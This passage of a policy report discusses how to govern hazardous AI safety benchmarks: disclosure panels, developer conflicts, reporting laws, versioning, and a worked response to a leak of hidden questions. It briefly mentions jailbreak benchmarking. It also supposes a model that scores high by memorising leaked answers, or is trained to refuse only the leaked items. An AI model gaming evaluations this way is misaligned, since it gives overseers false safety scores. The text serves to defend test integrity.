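A committee of 250 people can vote on the rules for deciding which questions are too dangerous to share, including what counts as hazardous, who judges it and how to appeal. A small panel can then apply those rules to individual questions, which the full committee cannot vote on because every member would have to read them. The panel can report how many questions it withheld and why.

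MLCommons consulted its working group on the disclosure plan but keeps the attack prompts itself. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. An existing policy determines when developers are notified of their results and when they may refuse to have them published. All eight systems in the jailbreak benchmark were open-weight, so their developers could refuse only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did.

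A right to decline is more worrying for closed systems. If developers can see their results and block the bad ones, the published grades will make AI systems look safer than they are. A benchmark's makers should therefore announce in advance which systems they will test, or at least report how many results they withheld at a developer's request.

Panel members can also have conflicts of interest. Two of the eight systems were Google's, and a Google DeepMind researcher was one of the benchmark's many co-authors. There is no evidence that this affected the results. But a panel that decides which results to publish should exclude anyone whose employer made the system in question, and should publish its members' names and employers.

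### Developers' interests and outsiders' knowledge

One worry is that AI developers will write rules that suit them. Companies' own safety frameworks partly support this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

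The researchers found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in descriptions of important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without logging the changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat from the original commitment.

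SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers worked, chose the criteria for these scores, and applying them took judgement. The study measured what companies had promised, not what they did. A framework that one company writes for itself also differs from an industry standard, which competitors and outsiders may have helped to write. Still, the results show how developers tend to write rules when nobody else has to agree to them.

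The opposite worry is that outsiders know too little about advanced models to write workable rules. STREAM dropped some criteria on expert advice, so outsiders do need such help. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Outsiders can therefore work around their lack of inside knowledge by drafting a rule from what at least one developer has already promised and asking the others to explain why they cannot do the same.

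Outsiders may also notice problems that engineers miss. On 31 March 2026, 18 American civil rights and civil society groups sent NIST comments on its draft guide to automated benchmarks. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NFHA, 2026) describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance applied the draft to the question of whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas because of their race. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when testers choose what to measure. A carefully run test could still miss discrimination if nobody had made detecting it an objective.

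The groups asked NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in areas such as housing and lending, to involve legal and compliance teams, and to advise testers on what to do when a test reveals harm. The last two requests apply just as well to tests for weapons knowledge, which don't cover discrimination.

The letter also shows that outsiders can give practical advice. The alliance warned that a company may withdraw the AI model that marks the answers, which would break the test. Its staff read the raw data and found errors that automated scoring had missed, including faulty prompt templates. Until NIST issues the final guide, nobody can tell whether the comments had any effect.

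The first worry is better supported than the second. Developers should advise on what is technically feasible and which details would help an attacker, because they often know more about both. But they should not have the deciding vote on danger thresholds or on what they must disclose about their own models.

### Reporting duties with legal force

Most of these standards are voluntary, but laws can require developers to report on their tests and can give voluntary standards some weight.

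The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories may leave out details that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

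California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice, so a document from ISO or the Frontier Model Forum can matter legally even though nobody has to follow it.

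Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The labels in the specimen report would be a good way to describe the redactions. The main difference from the EU is that developers do not routinely have to send the full text to a regulator, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read it unless someone demands it in an investigation.

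Stelling and colleagues note that a California developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to give state officials a nearly unredacted copy of their safety protocol on request. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so the June 2025 text is no longer a reliable guide to what developers must do.

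Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure that developers need to track. For each such law, they should check in the current text which reasons for redaction it permits, whether they must explain each redaction, how long they must keep the original and which officials can see it. A developer subject to several laws could prepare one full report for regulators and outside checkers, then make the public version from it. This would help prevent contradictions between the versions.

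### Versions, logs and retirement

A standard needs maintenance because scores can change when the test changes. Rewritten requests raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. MLCommons warns that the smaller increase does not show that models became safer, because it had changed the systems, prompts, attacks and automated judge.

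MLCommons plans to change the judge and the source of the prompts again in version 1.1. Under the International Network's numbering advice, it should arguably call that version 2.0, because readers would expect 1.0 and 1.1 to be comparable. If a benchmark's makers must replace a judge, they should mark a set of stored answers with both the old and new judges while the old one is still available, and publish the difference.

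The makers need two logs. The first identifies exactly what they ran. For example, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) records a hash of the test suite and the versions of the code and software packages. The second log records who received which questions, why and when, and when each recipient confirmed deleting them. It should also include suspected leaks, including false alarms.

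The condition for releasing withheld material should depend on why the makers withheld it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds its targets, attack instructions and patches while private disclosure of the software flaws is pending. That suits flaws that users can patch. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* withholds its full attack suites until the final version of the paper is public. This is convenient for the author and gives readers a definite date, but publication does not make an attack less dangerous. Hazardous questions should be released only after an expert has reviewed them and found that the danger has passed.

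Makers should also decide in advance when to retire a benchmark. Suppose every leading model scores about 97% on the fictional laboratory benchmark, and experts find that about six of its 200 answer keys are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would also score about 97%, so the test can no longer measure the leading models' progress. It may still be useful for small open-weight models, because a low score could help show that one of them lacks the skill. The makers could therefore retire the test for leading models first and for the rest later.

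Once a test is fully retired, its makers can release the harmless questions. They should keep the hazardous ones sealed, set another review date and ask former reviewers to delete their copies. They also need to keep enough records to settle disputes about old scores, for at least as long as the law requires.

### A leak of 30 hidden questions

Suppose an expert checking one topic of the fictional benchmark accidentally uploads 30 of its 40 questions, with their answers, to a public website. If the makers do nothing, a later model might memorise all 30 answers. If its real success rate were 65%, it would then score about 140 out of 200, or 70%. The five-point rise is within the margin of error, so readers might dismiss it as chance. But the model would score about 91% on the leaked topic and exceed the 85% danger limit without having become more dangerous.

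The leak could also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trained its model to refuse only those 30 questions, the total would fall to about 55%, but the model would still answer similar questions from an attacker.

ISO (2022) divides the joint handling of a software flaw into six stages: preparation, receipt, verification, development of a remedy, release and post-release. Test makers can use the same stages when questions leak, but their remedy is to replace the questions because they cannot undo the leak.

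1. *Preparation.* Before any leak, the makers appoint someone to take reports, keep the access log up to date and write spare questions for every topic.
2. *Receipt.* A researcher reports the file. The person in charge saves a copy, asks the website to remove the original and does not confirm in public that the questions are genuine, because that would draw attention to them. If the answers are hazardous, the makers tell their government contact the same day.
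3. *Verification.* Two people compare the file with the sealed questions. They cannot rely on hashes alone, because the copy may not be exact. The access log shows that only one expert had all 30 questions and when that expert received them, which gives the earliest possible date of the leak.
4. *Remedy.* The makers stop using the 30 questions for scores and bring in 30 spare ones. To compare their difficulty, they run both sets on several models whose training data ended before the leak. They also give developers hashes of long word sequences from the leaked questions, so that developers can search their training data for copies without receiving a tidy list of the questions.
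5. *Release.* The makers publish version 1.1.0, a new hash for the sealed set and a short notice. They tell governments and others who rely on the scores before they tell the public.
6. *Post-release.* The makers find out how the upload happened and change the rules for access if necessary. They also search for further copies every few months.

Until the replacements are ready, the makers can score models on the other 170 questions. If the original model had answered 20 of the leaked 30 correctly, its score would change from 130 out of 200 to 110 out of 170, which still rounds to 65%, with a slightly wider margin of error of about seven points. But the leaked topic would have only ten questions left. A model with a real success rate of 65% would get at least nine of those right, and so exceed the topic's 85% limit by chance, about 9% of the time. The makers should therefore suspend that limit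 and say so.

The leaked questions can still help detect contamination. A model that would normally answer 65% of them correctly has less than a 1% chance of getting 26 or more out of 30. If a new model does that well on the leaked questions but scores about 65% on their replacements, it was probably trained on the leaked file.

The public notice could read:

> Version 1.1.0 replaces 30 of the 200 hidden questions because people without approval may have seen those 30 from 3 March onwards. Scores remain valid for models whose training data is from before that date. Only version 1.1.0 is suitable for later models. An outside reviewer has checked the new questions and the access log.

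The notice gives readers what they need to interpret old and new scores. It does not name the topic, the website or the expert, or reveal which of the 30 questions any model answered correctly. If reviewers already hold question-by-question results, the makers should ask them to return or delete the results for those 30.
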